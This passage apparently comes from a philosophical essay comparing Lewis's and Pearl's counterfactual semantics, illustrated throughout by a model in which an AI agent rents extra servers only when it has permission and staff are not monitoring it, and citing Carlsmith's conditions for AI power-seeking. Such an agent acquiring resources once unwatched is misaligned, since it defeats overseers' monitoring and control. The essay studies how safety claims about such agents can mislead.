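An analyst who overlooks the monitoring might build a model with only A, G and Y, and the equation Y = AG. This equation fits every logged run, because all the logged runs with permission are unmonitored. Setting A to 1 in the actual run, where G is 1, gives Y = 1 × 1 = 1. The claim that was true in the original model is therefore false in this one, even though the agent and the run are the same.

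Dropping M need not change the verdict. Since M = 1 − D, an analyst could replace 1 − M with D and write Y = ADG, which still gives 0 under do(A=1). The verdict changed because the smaller model dropped monitoring without preserving the deployment decision's second path to the outcome.

McDonald (2022) argues in *Actual Causation* that a model is accurate of a situation only relative to a set of background possibilities, called a modal profile, so the smaller model may be accurate relative to one profile and inaccurate relative to another. In one of her examples, Sophie the pigeon pecks only at red things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks at it. If we hold fixed what the factory makes, a chip that was not scarlet would have been cyan, and she would not have pecked. If the chip could have been any color, it might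 have been crimson, and then she would have pecked.

The same is true of the equation Y = AG. If the developer's two deployments are the only possibilities, permission never comes with monitoring, and the equation is accurate. But the equation is false if an engineer could also grant permission to an agent while staff are monitoring it. So a safety claim based on a causal model also depends on which situations its author regards as possible, and the equations do not specify these.

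In McDonald's example, Suzy throws a brick through a window, and Billy would have thrown it if she had not. A model with only Suzy's throw and the window makes it true that the window would not have shattered without her throw. Adding Billy's throw makes this false. McDonald's rule is that a model must include anything that carries part, but not all, of one variable's influence on another. Billy's throw does this, because Suzy's throw affects the window both directly and by keeping the brick from Billy. A model could instead be required to include everything "relevant" or "essential", but she finds these words no clearer than Lewis's "similar". A rule to add variables until the counterfactual has the right truth value would assume the answer.

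This rule helps only in part in the server model. Some of the deployment decision's influence on renting goes through monitoring, so any model that includes D must also include M. But none of A's influence goes through monitoring, so the rule allows the model that contains only A, G and Y. To reject that model, we have to say that permission with monitoring is a possibility that matters.

### Whether "do" can be tested

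The definition of do(A=1) describes an operation on a set of equations, so McDonald treats intervention as purely formal until someone says what it represents. A test can count for or against the model only after someone specifies which acts in the world are instances of do(A=1). Defining them as the acts that change A and leave the other mechanisms alone relies on the model, because the model specifies what the other mechanisms are.

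Jørgensen and colleagues present the difficulty as a dialogue. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, and Sofia assures him that the first causes the second. She tells him to set the second to 5 and predicts that the first will keep its usual distribution. He makes the second quantity 5, but the first is now always 1. Sofia says that he intervened on the first as well. He tries again and gets the distribution she predicted, and she declares her theory confirmed. But she would accept an act as the right intervention only if its results matched her prediction. Her prediction has become that if Omar sets the second quantity to 5 without changing the distribution of the first, the second will be 5 and the first will have its usual distribution. This is true whichever quantity causes the other.

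The same thing could happen with the agent. Suppose an engineer switches on permission by hand, the monitoring turns off, and the agent rents extra servers. A critic concludes that M = 1 − A was the right equation. A defender of M = 1 − D replies that the engineer must have disturbed the monitoring too, and so performed do(A=1, M=0) instead of do(A=1). Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an act counts as an intervention only when its results match the model's prediction for that intervention, every model that fits the ordinary data also passes every experiment. Their proof concerns causal Bayesian networks, which use conditional probabilities in place of equations, but they think the point applies equally to structural causal models.

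They also show that the circular reading is hard to avoid, because it follows from four requirements that all look reasonable:

- An act whose results match the predictions for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No act counts as two interventions with different predictions.
- Whether an act counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
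- An act that creates statistical dependencies the model rules out is not an intervention.

If an act changes the data without creating forbidden dependencies, some intervention in the model, perhaps a complicated one on several variables, predicts exactly the data that the act produced. By the first requirement, the act counts as that intervention, and by the second, it cannot count as one with different predictions. The third requirement means we can't avoid this result by leaving the complicated intervention off the list. So an act counts as an intervention only when the model has predicted its results correctly.

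### Ways out of the circle

We must drop one of the four requirements. We could insist, for instance, that every act under test changes a single variable. Then the engineer's experiment does refute M = 1 − D, because in that model no change to A alone would have turned off the monitoring. But sensible models also fail whenever some available act disturbs two things at once, and such acts are hard to rule out. Jørgensen and colleagues find a similar problem with the option of accepting only interventions that completely cut a variable off from its causes.

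A third option is to count only the simplest act that brings about the change. This fits how people talk about experiments. For example, a study of the effects of smoking should not enroll people who take up running to make up for the cigarettes. But the verdict can depend on how "simple" is defined. In another of the paper's examples, a figure chooses among three positions on the left and three on the right. Two of the left positions carry a reward, and the third carries a penalty. If the simplest way to go left is to pick a left position at random, then going left brings a reward two times in three, as a model fitted to the ordinary data predicts. If the simplest way is the one that takes the fewest steps, the figure always ends up at the penalty, and the same model fails. Pearl regarded similarity as an afterthought that his theory could do without, but Jørgensen and colleagues answer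 that something much like it is basic to this option.

Gallow replies differently, by saying what makes an equation correct without mentioning interventions. On his theory, an equation is correct if it holds throughout a suitable region of possible worlds. The region must be closed, meaning that starting from any world in it and supposing any values for the model's other variables never leads outside it. An intervention on a variable is then a supposition that leaves the region for that variable's equation but stays inside the regions for all the others. He proves that equations correct in this sense remain correct under any number of interventions on other variables, which no finite list of true counterfactuals would guarantee.

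In Gallow's example, two riflemen fire when their captain gives the order. Bribing the captain to give it would make the left rifleman fire, but it is not an intervention on the rifleman, because he is still obeying the captain. This distinction does not depend on whether the results match anyone's prediction, so the reply avoids the circularity. However, to say which worlds belong to the region, Gallow borrows a selection function of the kind that Stalnaker and Lewis use, and he leaves open which one. The result for Y = AG depends on that choice. If, on the supposition that the agent has permission, the function selects worlds where staff are still watching, Y = AG is incorrect. If it selects worlds where the developer chose the trusted deployment, Y = AG passes.

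For software, there is often a more practical answer. Jørgensen and colleagues make an exception for artificial neural networks at the level of individual neurons. Engineers build the network as a set of equations, which gives us an independent reason to treat those equations as the causal model and leaves no real doubt about what it means to set one neuron's activation. Similarly, the permission in the server model is a setting in a file, and the monitoring code reads either that setting or the deployment decision. Anyone with access to the code can check whether M = 1 − D or M = 1 − A is correct without first deciding what counts as an intervention.

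No file contains a line that sets the disposition G. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of an intervention to make a language model more honest. A developer might train it on human feedback, or on feedback guided by a written set of principles, and researchers have no shared understanding of whether these are the same intervention. "If the agent had been given permission" can therefore have a fairly definite meaning once the assessor names the setting to change and the systems to leave running, but for "if the agent had lacked the disposition" to have a comparable meaning, someone must specify how the agent would have come to lack it and what else about the agent would have stayed the same.

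## Where the two semantics agree, where they differ and how to choose

Lewis's ranking and Pearl's procedure both imply that the restricted agent would not have rented extra servers even with permission, because staff would still have been watching. The two semantics agree for causal models without loops, such as the server model, as long as the antecedent only lists values of variables. Otherwise they can disagree.

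### Three axioms

*An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (Galles and Pearl, 1998) compares the two semantics by their axioms, the general principles that counterfactuals obey in each. The notation [X=x](Y=y) means "if X had been x, Y would have been y". Three principles matter here.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effectiveness | [X=x](X=x) | Setting X to x makes X equal x. |
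| Composition | If [X=x](W=w) and [X=x](Y=y), then [X=x, W=w](Y=y) | Forcing W to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. |
| Reversibility | If [X=x, W=w](Y=y) and [X=x, Y=y](W=w), then [X=x](Y=y) | If, once X is x, W=w would bring about Y=y and Y=y would bring about W=w, then X=x is enough to bring about Y=y. |

The server model provides an example of composition. If someone had given the restricted agent permission, staff would have monitored it and it would have rented nothing extra. So it would also have rented nothing extra if someone had given it permission and locked the monitoring on.

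Galles and Pearl showed that effectiveness and composition are enough to derive every valid principle for models without feedback, if we know the order in which the variables depend on one another. Both axioms also hold on Lewis's semantics, so they concluded that the causal interpretation of these models puts no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond Lewis's own. Reversibility also holds in their models with feedback but fails on Lewis's semantics, so they thought Lewis's axioms missed something about feedback.

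### Halpern's correction

Halpern (2018), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, first published in 2013, pointed out that this argument supports the opposite conclusion. Causal models without loops satisfy reversibility as well as the axioms of Lewis's that Galles and Pearl examined, and the extra axiom makes them more restricted than Lewis's structures.

One of Halpern's examples shows what the extra axiom, reversibility, excludes. An AI version could involve two copies of an agent, each inclined to do what the other does. With permission, neither would rent a server, but if either did, the other would too. Lewis's semantics allows this because the closest world with permission can be one where neither rents, while a more distant one has both renting. Reversibility forbids this combination. In a model without loops, at most one copy can depend on the other.

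Pearl told Halpern in 2010 that he had meant to compare loop-free causal models with loop-free Lewis structures. Nobody had defined a loop-free Lewis structure, so Halpern defined it as one whose variables can be ordered so that forcing a later variable to some value never changes an earlier one. He then proved that the same counterfactuals are valid in both kinds of model if every antecedent is a list of variable values.

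The proof translates each kind into the other. To turn a causal model into a Lewis structure, Halpern treats every assignment of values to the variables as a world and the solution of the changed equations as the closest world. For the restricted run, the closest world with A=1 is therefore D=0, A=1, M=1, G=1, Y=0. To translate in the other direction, he goes through the variables in order and builds each one's equation from the conditionals about what value it would have if the earlier variables had given values.

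The match breaks down for a slightly wider class of models, which may contain loops but whose equations still have exactly one solution under every intervention. Halpern's example needs three variables. Let R₁, R₂ and R₃ be 1 when agents 1, 2 and 3 rent a server, with these equations:

R₁ = R₃(1 − R₂)

R₂ = R₁(1 − R₃)

R₃ = R₂(1 − R₁)

The three agents form a ring, and each one rents exactly when the agent before it rents and the agent after it does not. Without intervention, none of them rents. Under do(R₁=1), R₃ = R₂ × 0 = 0, and therefore R₂ = 1 × 1 = 1. So if agent 1 had rented, agent 2 would have rented and agent 3 would not have. The same rule applies to every agent, so if any one of them had rented, the next would have rented and the third would not have.

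No ordering of worlds makes all three conditionals true. Take a closest world where at least one agent rents, and suppose agent 1 rents in it. No world where agent 1 rents is closer, so by the first conditional agent 2 rents there and agent 3 does not. But this is also a closest world where agent 2 rents, so agent 3 does rent there, a contradiction. Starting from agent 2 or agent 3 leads to the same contradiction. The wider class and Lewis's structures are therefore incomparable, since each allows something the other forbids.

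This proof also shows where Galles and Pearl went wrong. They had set aside an axiom of Lewis's about "or" in antecedents, on the grounds that interventions never contain an "or". None of the three conditionals contains one either, yet the proof goes through the supposition that agent 1, agent 2 or agent 3 rents. In Halpern's axiom system, the principle it needs is this:

If A □→ C and B □→ C, then (A or B) □→ C.

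He showed that the contradiction cannot be derived from the other axioms without it.

The ring matters little for most assessments. Halpern knew of no interesting real situation that calls for such a model and doubted that these are good models of causation. He also suggested that adding time may remove loops, and it does here. If each agent reacts to what the others did in the previous round, the model has no loops. Agent 2 then starts renting one round after agent 1, so in a world where agent 1 rents in every round, agent 2 does not rent in every round, and the contradiction disappears. Anyone who models agents that respond to one another should therefore give the variables time steps before choosing a semantics.

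### Differences that affect safety claims

Lewis's semantics accepts any antecedent that is true in some world, while Pearl's original semantics accepts only lists of variable values, such as "A=1 and M=0". In *Complex antecedents in causal counterfactuals*, Lassiter grants that this restriction may be harmless for some modelling purposes, but thinks it is unacceptable in a theory of ordinary language meant to compete with similarity accounts.

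Even a simple "not" can make an antecedent ambiguous. Suppose an agent may rent no servers at permission level 0, one at level 1 and two at level 2, and always rents as many as it is allowed. "If its permission had not been at level 0" leaves open whether the level would have been 1 or 2. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, extend causal models to such antecedents by counting the conditional as true if at least one way of meeting the antecedent leads to the consequent. Under this rule, which they apply to an example with the same equations, "it would have rented one server" and "it would have rented two" are both true. No Lewis structure makes both true. They admit that their rule looks ad hoc, and an assessor can avoid the problem by naming the level.

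The semantics also differ over conditional excluded middle (either A □→ C or A □→ ¬C), which fails for Lewis because he allows ties for the closest world. It holds in a loop-free causal model, where each intervention has one solution. Suppose an agent would pick one of two cloud providers at random if it had permission, but it is restricted and never makes the draw. On Lewis's semantics, "it would have rented from the first provider" and "it would not have rented from the first provider" can both be false. A causal model puts the draw in a background variable that has a value in every run, even when the agent draws nothing, so one of the two sentences is true, although nobody may know which. This assumes something close to the facts about unperformed chance processes that Hájek rejects. An assessor who doubts that such facts exist can still use the model, but should report the probability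 of each answer.

Nested conditionals, of the form "if A, then if B, C", create a more surprising difference. Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, extended Pearl's semantics to cover them and found that modus ponens fails. Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". The server model can supply a counterexample. Take a run in a trusted deployment, with D=1, A=1, M=0, G=1 and Y=1, and consider this argument:

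- If the agent had permission and nobody was monitoring it, then if the deployment had been restricted, it would have rented extra servers.
- The agent has permission and nobody is monitoring it.
- So if the deployment had been restricted, it would have rented extra servers.

To evaluate the first line, we replace the equations for A and M with the constants 1 and 0, and then set D to 0. Since A and M no longer depend on D, Y is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the line is true. The second line is true of this run. For the conclusion, we set D to 0 in the original model, which gives A = 0, M = 1 and Y = 0, so the conclusion is false. Setting A and M to the values they already had changed no facts about the run, but it removed their dependence on the deployment decision. On Lewis's semantics, the closest world where a true antecedent holds is the actual one, so supposing a true antecedent can't remove that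 dependence. The first line is then false, and modus ponens remains valid.

Vandenburgh, in *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, keeps modus ponens by changing the values of background variables instead of replacing equations. When the antecedent is already true, nothing needs to change. But this method can make a different set of counterfactuals true in the server model. Suppose we add a background switch that can grant permission directly. Flipping it is one minimal way to give the restricted agent permission. Another is to change the developer's reasons, and so the deployment. Vandenburgh's basic rule requires the consequent to hold either way. Since the agent rents in the trusted deployment, "with permission, it would not have rented extra servers" is now false. He describes a stricter rule that would make this counterfactual true again by preferring changes that leave more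 of the other variables alone, but that rule is itself a measure of similarity.

Stern (2021), in *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds*, instead gives up the simple link between a conditional and its nearest worlds. He adapts Vann McGee's semantics, in which a sentence is true or false under a set of hypotheses and each "if" adds a hypothesis to the set. The first line of the argument then means roughly that if the agent had had permission and no monitoring, and the deployment had been restricted, it would have rented, and nobody would expect the conclusion to follow from that. Anyone writing a safety report can use the same remedy by putting all the conditions into one antecedent.

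Finally, the two semantics treat later chance events differently. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser noticed a case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which someone declines to bet on heads and the coin lands heads. It seems true that if they had bet heads, they would have won. But Lewis's ranking gives approximate match little or no weight, so it doesn't favor worlds where the coin still lands heads. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. Suppose that an hour into the restricted run, a random draw selects the agent's account for an audit. "If it had rented extra servers at the start, the audit would have caught it" is true in a causal model that treats the draw as a background variable, but not on Lewis's ranking, because the draw comes after the renting and could go either way without a miracle.

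### Whether mechanisms make similarity unnecessary

Pearl's case against similarity has considerable support. Stern reports three complaints by the philosopher James Woodward: Lewis's criteria give wrong results for some counterfactuals, are too unclear to settle others, and have no obvious appeal to anyone who might use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Michael Morreau, who uses Arrow's theorem, a result about combining voters' rankings, to suggest that there is no unproblematic way to combine many respects of similarity into one overall measure. Someone who already has the server model can avoid these problems by calculating the answer from it.

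But a modeller has to choose the equations. Briggs quotes Ned Hall's view that causal models are a way of "selectively representing aspects of an antecedently understood counterfactual structure". On this view, the modeller must already know which counterfactuals are true to write the equations.

Such judgments enter a model through the choice of background variables. G is a background variable, so its value stays fixed and the agent keeps its disposition when we move it to a trusted deployment. By making G a background variable, we decide that the relevant worlds are those where the agent has the same disposition. That would be a mistake if trusted deployments also came with different instructions that affected the disposition. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, say that which variables belong in the background "depends on the situation". A central bank should treat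 the interest rate as something its model determines, while a company deciding whether to borrow can take it as given.

Galles and Pearl themselves derived a measure of similarity from interventions. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one world as closer than another if it takes fewer local interventions to get between it and the actual world. In the server model, this count produces a tie. One intervention on A leads from the restricted run to a world with permission and monitoring, and one intervention on D leads to a world with permission and no monitoring. The agent rents in only one of them. To break the tie, we have to make a judgment of similarity, that changing the permission is a smaller departure than changing the deployment decision.

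So Pearl is right about finished models but not about building them. His approach still has an advantage for software, though a much smaller one for the disposition G. Engineers can check an equation such as M = 1 − D against the code, but they can't look up whether a world with monitoring is more like ours than a world without it.

### Two attempts to join the approaches

Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues keep Lewis's closest worlds but calculate closeness from causal rules. Each of their worlds consists of a set of facts and a set of rules that the facts obey. World S′ is at least as close to the actual world as S″ if it meets two conditions:

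- S′ keeps every actual rule that S″ keeps.
- S′ changes no fact that S″ leaves alone.

A small miracle is then a minimal change to the rules, which in the server model are the equations for A, M and Y. There are two ways to give the restricted agent permission. The first is to drop the rule A = D and change nothing else, so that monitoring continues and the agent rents no extra servers. The second is to keep all three rules and change D, A, M and Y, so that the agent rents them. The first changes fewer facts and the second keeps more rules, so neither is closer. "It would have rented extra servers" and "it would not have rented extra servers" are therefore both false.

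That result exposes a gap in the claim rather than a failure of the semantics, since the speaker didn't say what to hold fixed. Because this semantics treats the rules as part of the world, a speaker can mention them in the antecedent. "If the agent had had permission while the deployment stayed restricted, it would not have rented extra servers" is true. So is "if the agent had had permission, with all three rules in force and the disposition unchanged, it would have rented extra servers."

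Halpern and Pass define actual causation, or what caused a particular event, in a way that works with any semantics for counterfactuals. On their definition, A is a cause of B if A and B are both true and there is some true C such that, had A been false while C stayed true, B would have been false. A must also contain nothing superfluous. Whether the definition allows backtracking depends on which facts C may include.

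In the restricted run, the agent did not rent extra servers. Under the server model's equations, neither the lack of permission nor the monitoring was a cause of this by itself, because either one would have stopped the agent without the other. The two together were a cause, and so was the decision to restrict the deployment. A report that credits the permission system alone for the lack of rentals would therefore be wrong.

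The choice of semantics can still change the answer. Halpern and Pass imagine Bob in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. Under the standard definition for causal models, his running away is a cause because some code he could have entered would have worked. Under a closest-world version that limits C to a list of plain facts, running away is a cause only if he would have entered the right code. Halpern and Pass find the second result more reasonable for a 100-digit code, but arguably not for a one-digit code. The same question arises for an agent that could type any password but knows none.

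### Matching the semantics to the claim

| Kind of claim | Better choice | Sign of the wrong choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent would do if engineers changed a named setting | Causal model | People argue about which world is more similar when they could read the code |
| What would have happened if a later random draw had come out as it did | Causal model, with the draw as a background variable | The claim fails only because the draw might have gone differently |
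| How several agents would respond to one another | Causal model with time steps | The equations have no solution or several, or no ordering of worlds fits the conditionals |
| An antecedent for which the model has no variable, such as a different company having trained the agent | Closest worlds, with a list of what stays the same | The analyst adds a 0-or-1 variable whose value 1 covers changes with different effects |
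| An antecedent about the rules themselves, such as monitoring that worked differently | Closest worlds, with the rules counted as facts about each world | The antecedent contradicts an equation, and no setting of the variables expresses it |
| A conditional inside another conditional | Closest worlds, or a causal model with all the conditions in one antecedent | Supposing something already true changes the verdict |

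## Saying what "able to" changes

An agent that is "able to acquire resources" may have the skill to run a server, permission to rent one, money to pay for it, or nobody in a position to stop it. It can have any of these without the others. In the restricted run of the server model, Y stays 0 if the agent only gets permission, do(A=1), but becomes 1 if staff also stop monitoring it, do(A=1, M=0). So "it would not rent extra servers if able to" is true if "able" means having permission, and false if it means having permission without being monitored. The model has no variables for skill or money, so it can't be used to evaluate the claim under those meanings.

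### Skill and opportunity

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve. She has the specific ability only when she stands at the service line with a racquet and ball. Similarly, a language model that knows how to order and configure a server but has no account with a provider has the general ability to do so, but not the specific ability.

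If we suppose that the model gets an account, we change only its surroundings. Supposing that it gets a new skill is harder, because models usually gain skills through further training, which can also change the disposition G. Asking what this model would do if it were skilled enough to run its own servers is therefore close to asking about a different model, perhaps next year's, and an assessor can't assume that the two have the same disposition.

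### Trying and succeeding

According to one long-standing analysis, someone is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. On this analysis, "if the system were able to acquire resources, it would not" has a second conditional inside its antecedent. It means that if the system were such that it would acquire resources if it tried, it would not acquire any.

To represent this, the server model needs a variable T, which is 1 when the agent tries to rent extra servers. T's place in the model depends on whether monitoring deters the agent from trying or leads staff to block the attempt.

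| | Monitoring deters | Staff block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trying | T = A(1 − M)G | T = AG |
| Renting | Y = AT | Y = A(1 − M)T |

Substituting T into the equation for Y gives the original Y = A(1 − M)G in both versions, because A × A = A when A is 0 or 1. But the agents differ in ability under do(A=1). The deterred agent doesn't try, though it would succeed if it did, so it is able to rent servers and refrains. The blocked agent tries and fails, so on the conditional analysis it isn't able to rent them, and permission alone doesn't make the antecedent true. An assessor who records only completed rentals can't tell these agents apart, but one who records attempted rentals can.

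To suppose that the agent is able while leaving its choice open, we have to change how Y depends on T, by replacing the equation for Y with Y = T. Setting T or Y to 1 doesn't do this. With do(T=1) we force the agent to try, which tests whether it is able but not whether it would try. With do(Y=1) we force it to rent. Some models have a variable that changes the equation in the right way. In the deterrence version, for example, setting A to 1 turns Y = AT into Y = T. For a missing skill there may be no such variable, and then we have to write the new equation ourselves.

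The conditional analysis has well-known counterexamples. In one, a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. It is false that she would have made it if she had tried, yet she presumably had the ability. Defenders can reply that she had the general ability but lacked the specific one on that occasion. This is a reason to state an AI agent's ability as its chance of success over many attempts, since a single failure shows very little.

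### Whether the agent knows

Suppose we replace the equation for Y with Y = T and leave A at 0. The agent would now succeed if it tried, but it has no information that its situation has changed, so T = A(1 − M)G is still 0 and it doesn't try.

This kind of awareness is central to the definition of an agent that Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose. On their definition, agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares on ice. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

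0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose someone swaps the two probabilities for the cheese. A mouse that knows about the swap chooses left and keeps its 0.70. A mouse that doesn't know still chooses right, and its chance falls to 0.30.

To represent the difference, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. An intervention on an ordinary variable changes its value after the agent has settled on a way of choosing, so the agent can't adapt. An intervention on a mechanism variable comes before the agent settles on one, and one mechanism can influence another, so a change in where the cheese tends to be can change how the mouse chooses. If the mouse plays many rounds, swapping the probabilities in every round intervenes on a mechanism, because the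 mouse can learn about the swap, while moving the cheese in one late round intervenes on an ordinary variable.

In the server model, let K be 1 when the agent knows that it has permission, and let T = K(1 − M)G. Normally K = A, and the earlier results still hold. But an engineer could grant permission without telling the agent. Under do(A=1, M=0, K=0), T and Y are both 0, even though the agent has permission, nobody is watching, and it has the disposition. The test looks reassuring only because the agent didn't know it had permission. The agent's beliefs about monitoring matter in the same way, since monitoring deters only an agent that expects it.

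Kenton and colleagues apply their definition strictly. A thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, although the thermostat together with its designers is one. They say the same of most policies learned by reinforcement learning (training by reward), which stop changing once training ends. A language model's weights don't change during a run either, but the model can read in its instructions that it now has permission and act accordingly. So "if the agent had been able to rent servers" could mean that it had the ability without knowing, that it read about the ability during the run, or that its developer trained it in an environment where it always had the ability. An agent trained that way might have a different G, so a claim about the present model should normally say that the agent reads about its permission during the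 run.

The antecedent should also specify how long permission lasts. Hájek's problem about the last instant of the year showed why an assessor should say when permission begins. Even permission from the start of a run may not last long enough to be worth using. Extra computing power might help an agent that must finish a coding task within ten minutes, but the agent might not have time to get it. If it doesn't try, that is weak evidence about what it would do with permission for a month.

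### Options and motives

The ten-minute deadline comes from the second essay in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He lists conditions that an AI must meet before it seeks power in the way people fear when they worry about losing control of AI. It must make plans, act on them, and consider plans that involve seizing power. It must care about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be useful. Its options and motives must together make seizing power the better choice from its own point of view.

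Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she succeeds she will have to live on the run. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how content she is in her job. We can put invented numbers on this. Suppose a successful theft is worth 10 to her, all things considered, a failed one −20, and staying in her job 2. If s is her chance of success, she steals when

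10s − 20(1 − s) > 2

which means when s is above about 0.73. At an even chance the left side is −5, so she stays honest. At a chance of 0.9 it is 7, so she steals. Her motives are the same in both cases. "She would not steal if able to" is true of her at even odds and false at nine to one, so the antecedent has to say how good the agent's chances are.

The same separation deals with another counterexample to the conditional analysis. Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red candy. If he chose to take a piece, he would take it, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so he seems unable to take one. Suppose training has given a model an equally strong aversion to acquiring resources. If we call this an inability, then "if it were able to" describes the model without the aversion, which may be what made it safe. Assessors should therefore count aversions as motives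 and hold them fixed, which in the server model means changing A, M or K but not G.

Carlsmith distinguishes controlling an AI's options from controlling its motives, and thinks most good conduct among people comes from a mixture of the two. If "able to" has no limit, "would not acquire resources if able to" implies that the AI would be trustworthy even with unlimited power, a standard we don't apply to our neighbors. In a safety report, the claim usually only has to hold for the options that the deployment could plausibly give the AI, including those it could get for itself.

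### What the agent could have reached

A structural causal model puts no limit on which values we can set. *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield) describes a system that sounds an alarm but leaves its human operator too little time to respond. The operator doesn't abort the process, and a bad outcome follows. No action open to the operator would have prevented it, but setting "the operator aborts" to 1 in the model does prevent it, which wrongly suggests that the operator could have done so.

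The proposed remedy adds to the model the variables each agent controls, the resources each action uses, and the conditions under which the agent may take it, judged by what the agent can observe. An agent was "able to" bring about an outcome if some sequence of its own permitted actions leads to that outcome within the agent's available resources. To suppose that an agent is able, we relax a condition or give it more resources until such a sequence exists, and we leave open whether the agent follows it.

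The definition extends to groups. An agent with a budget and another with permission may be able to rent a server together even if neither can alone. Testing each agent separately would miss this. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a suitable sequence of limited length exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For a large system, an assessor will usually have to rely on an incomplete search, which can miss a sequence that exists.

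An assessor may still ask about abilities that the agent could not have obtained for itself. The restricted agent may have no way to grant itself permission, but an engineer could grant it, so a claim about a deployment with that permission makes sense. The limits on what the agent could obtain for itself matter more when someone wants to blame or credit it for what it did.

### Able in one way or another

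People often use "able to" to mean a disjunction: the agent has permission, or a stolen password, or money of its own. If the principle called simplification of disjunctive antecedents holds, a claim about all the routes together also covers each route separately, so "if A or B, would C" implies both "if A, would C" and "if B, would C". A reader of a safety report would probably assume that it holds.

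Lewis's semantics doesn't support the principle, because it considers only the closest worlds where A or B is true. For example, "if the agent had had permission with staff watching, or permission with nobody watching, it would not have rented extra servers" is true on Lewis's ranking, because staff are still watching in the closest world where the agent has permission. But the sentence is false if its only condition is permission with nobody watching.

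Thomas McKay and Peter van Inwagen gave a famous argument against simplification. The sentence "If Spain had joined either side in World War II, it would have joined the Axis" seems acceptable. But by simplification, it implies that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis, which is absurd. Schwarz reports that defenders of simplification reply that the first sentence is appropriate only if there is no way Spain would have joined the Allies, and that the odd conclusion is then true. An assessor can avoid the dispute by writing a separate conditional for each route.

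Anthony Kenny pointed out that, on request, he was able to pick a card that was either red or black, but was not able to pick a red card or to pick a black card. Similarly, an agent that sends thousands of speculative requests may be almost sure to obtain money or computing power without being able to obtain either one in particular. Someone who tested for each resource separately could then find no ability at all.

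In *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018) tested how people understand complex antecedents. They described a hallway with a light and two switches, A and B. The light is on when both switches are in the same position and off otherwise. Both switches are currently up, so the light is on. Each online participant judged one target sentence and one control sentence as true, false or indeterminate. The researchers discarded 38% of the responses, mostly because participants got the control sentence wrong, and kept 1,425.

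| Antecedent | Light in the consequent | Responses | True | False | Indeterminate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch A down | Off | 256 | 66% | 2% | 32% |
| Switch B down | Off | 235 | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| Switch A or switch B down | Off | 362 | 69% | 4% | 27% |
| Switch A and switch B not both up | Off | 372 | 22% | 37% | 41% |
| Switch A and switch B not both up | On | 200 | 22% | 32% | 47% |

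"Switch A or switch B is down" and "switch A and switch B are not both up" are true in the same situations. In a pretest with both switches down, 81% of participants judged the first sentence true and 91% the second. But participants judged conditionals very differently depending on which sentence was the antecedent. When the wiring was changed so that the light was on only if both switches were up, 85% accepted the "not both up" sentence with "off", so difficulty understanding "not both up" doesn't explain the difference.

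These results are a problem for any theory based on closest worlds, whatever it means by "close". A closest world where the switches are not both up is also a closest world where A is down or a closest world where B is down. So if the light is off in all the closest worlds where A is down and all the closest worlds where B is down, it must also be off in all the closest worlds where the switches are not both up. Most participants evidently also considered the case where both switches are down. Ciardelli and colleagues explain this by dividing facts into background and foreground. When we suppose that A is down, we hold B's position fixed as background, but when we suppose that the two are not both up, we treat both positions as foreground and consider every combination that fits. With "or", we make two separate suppositions, so we change one switch at a time.

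The restricted agent has the same structure, because its lack of permission and the staff's monitoring both hold it back. A developer might make two claims about these safeguards.

- If the agent had had permission or nobody had been monitoring it, it would not have rented extra servers.
- If the two safeguards had not both been in place, it would not have rented extra servers.

Y is 0 under do(A=1). It is also 0 under do(M=0), because the agent still has no permission. So the claim with "or" is true if we take one failure at a time. The claim with "not both" also covers the case where both safeguards fail, and Y is 1 in that case. Both claims are true on any closest-world theory in which the agent stays quiet after each single failure, but the experiment suggests that most readers would reject the claim with "not both". They would be right to reject it, because a trusted deployment removes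 both safeguards at once.

The background and foreground explanation is less secure than the data. Lassiter's *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* finds several cases where it makes wrong predictions. McHugh and Klockowicz later tested a rule that Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories both support: if A would bring B, B would bring A, and A would bring C, then B would bring C. Participants who accepted the premises rejected the conclusion in 28% of cases, which Ciardelli and colleagues' account couldn't explain either.

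### Disjunctive interventions

Pearl's procedure has a different difficulty with "or", because "2 or 3" isn't a constant that can replace an equation. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, Pearl uses the example of diners who wish they had asked their taxi driver to take them to either of the other two restaurants in town. Drivers take 80% of customers to restaurant 1 and 10% each to restaurants 2 and 3. If drivers could no longer go to restaurant 1, it might seem that restaurants 2 and 3 would each get half the customers.

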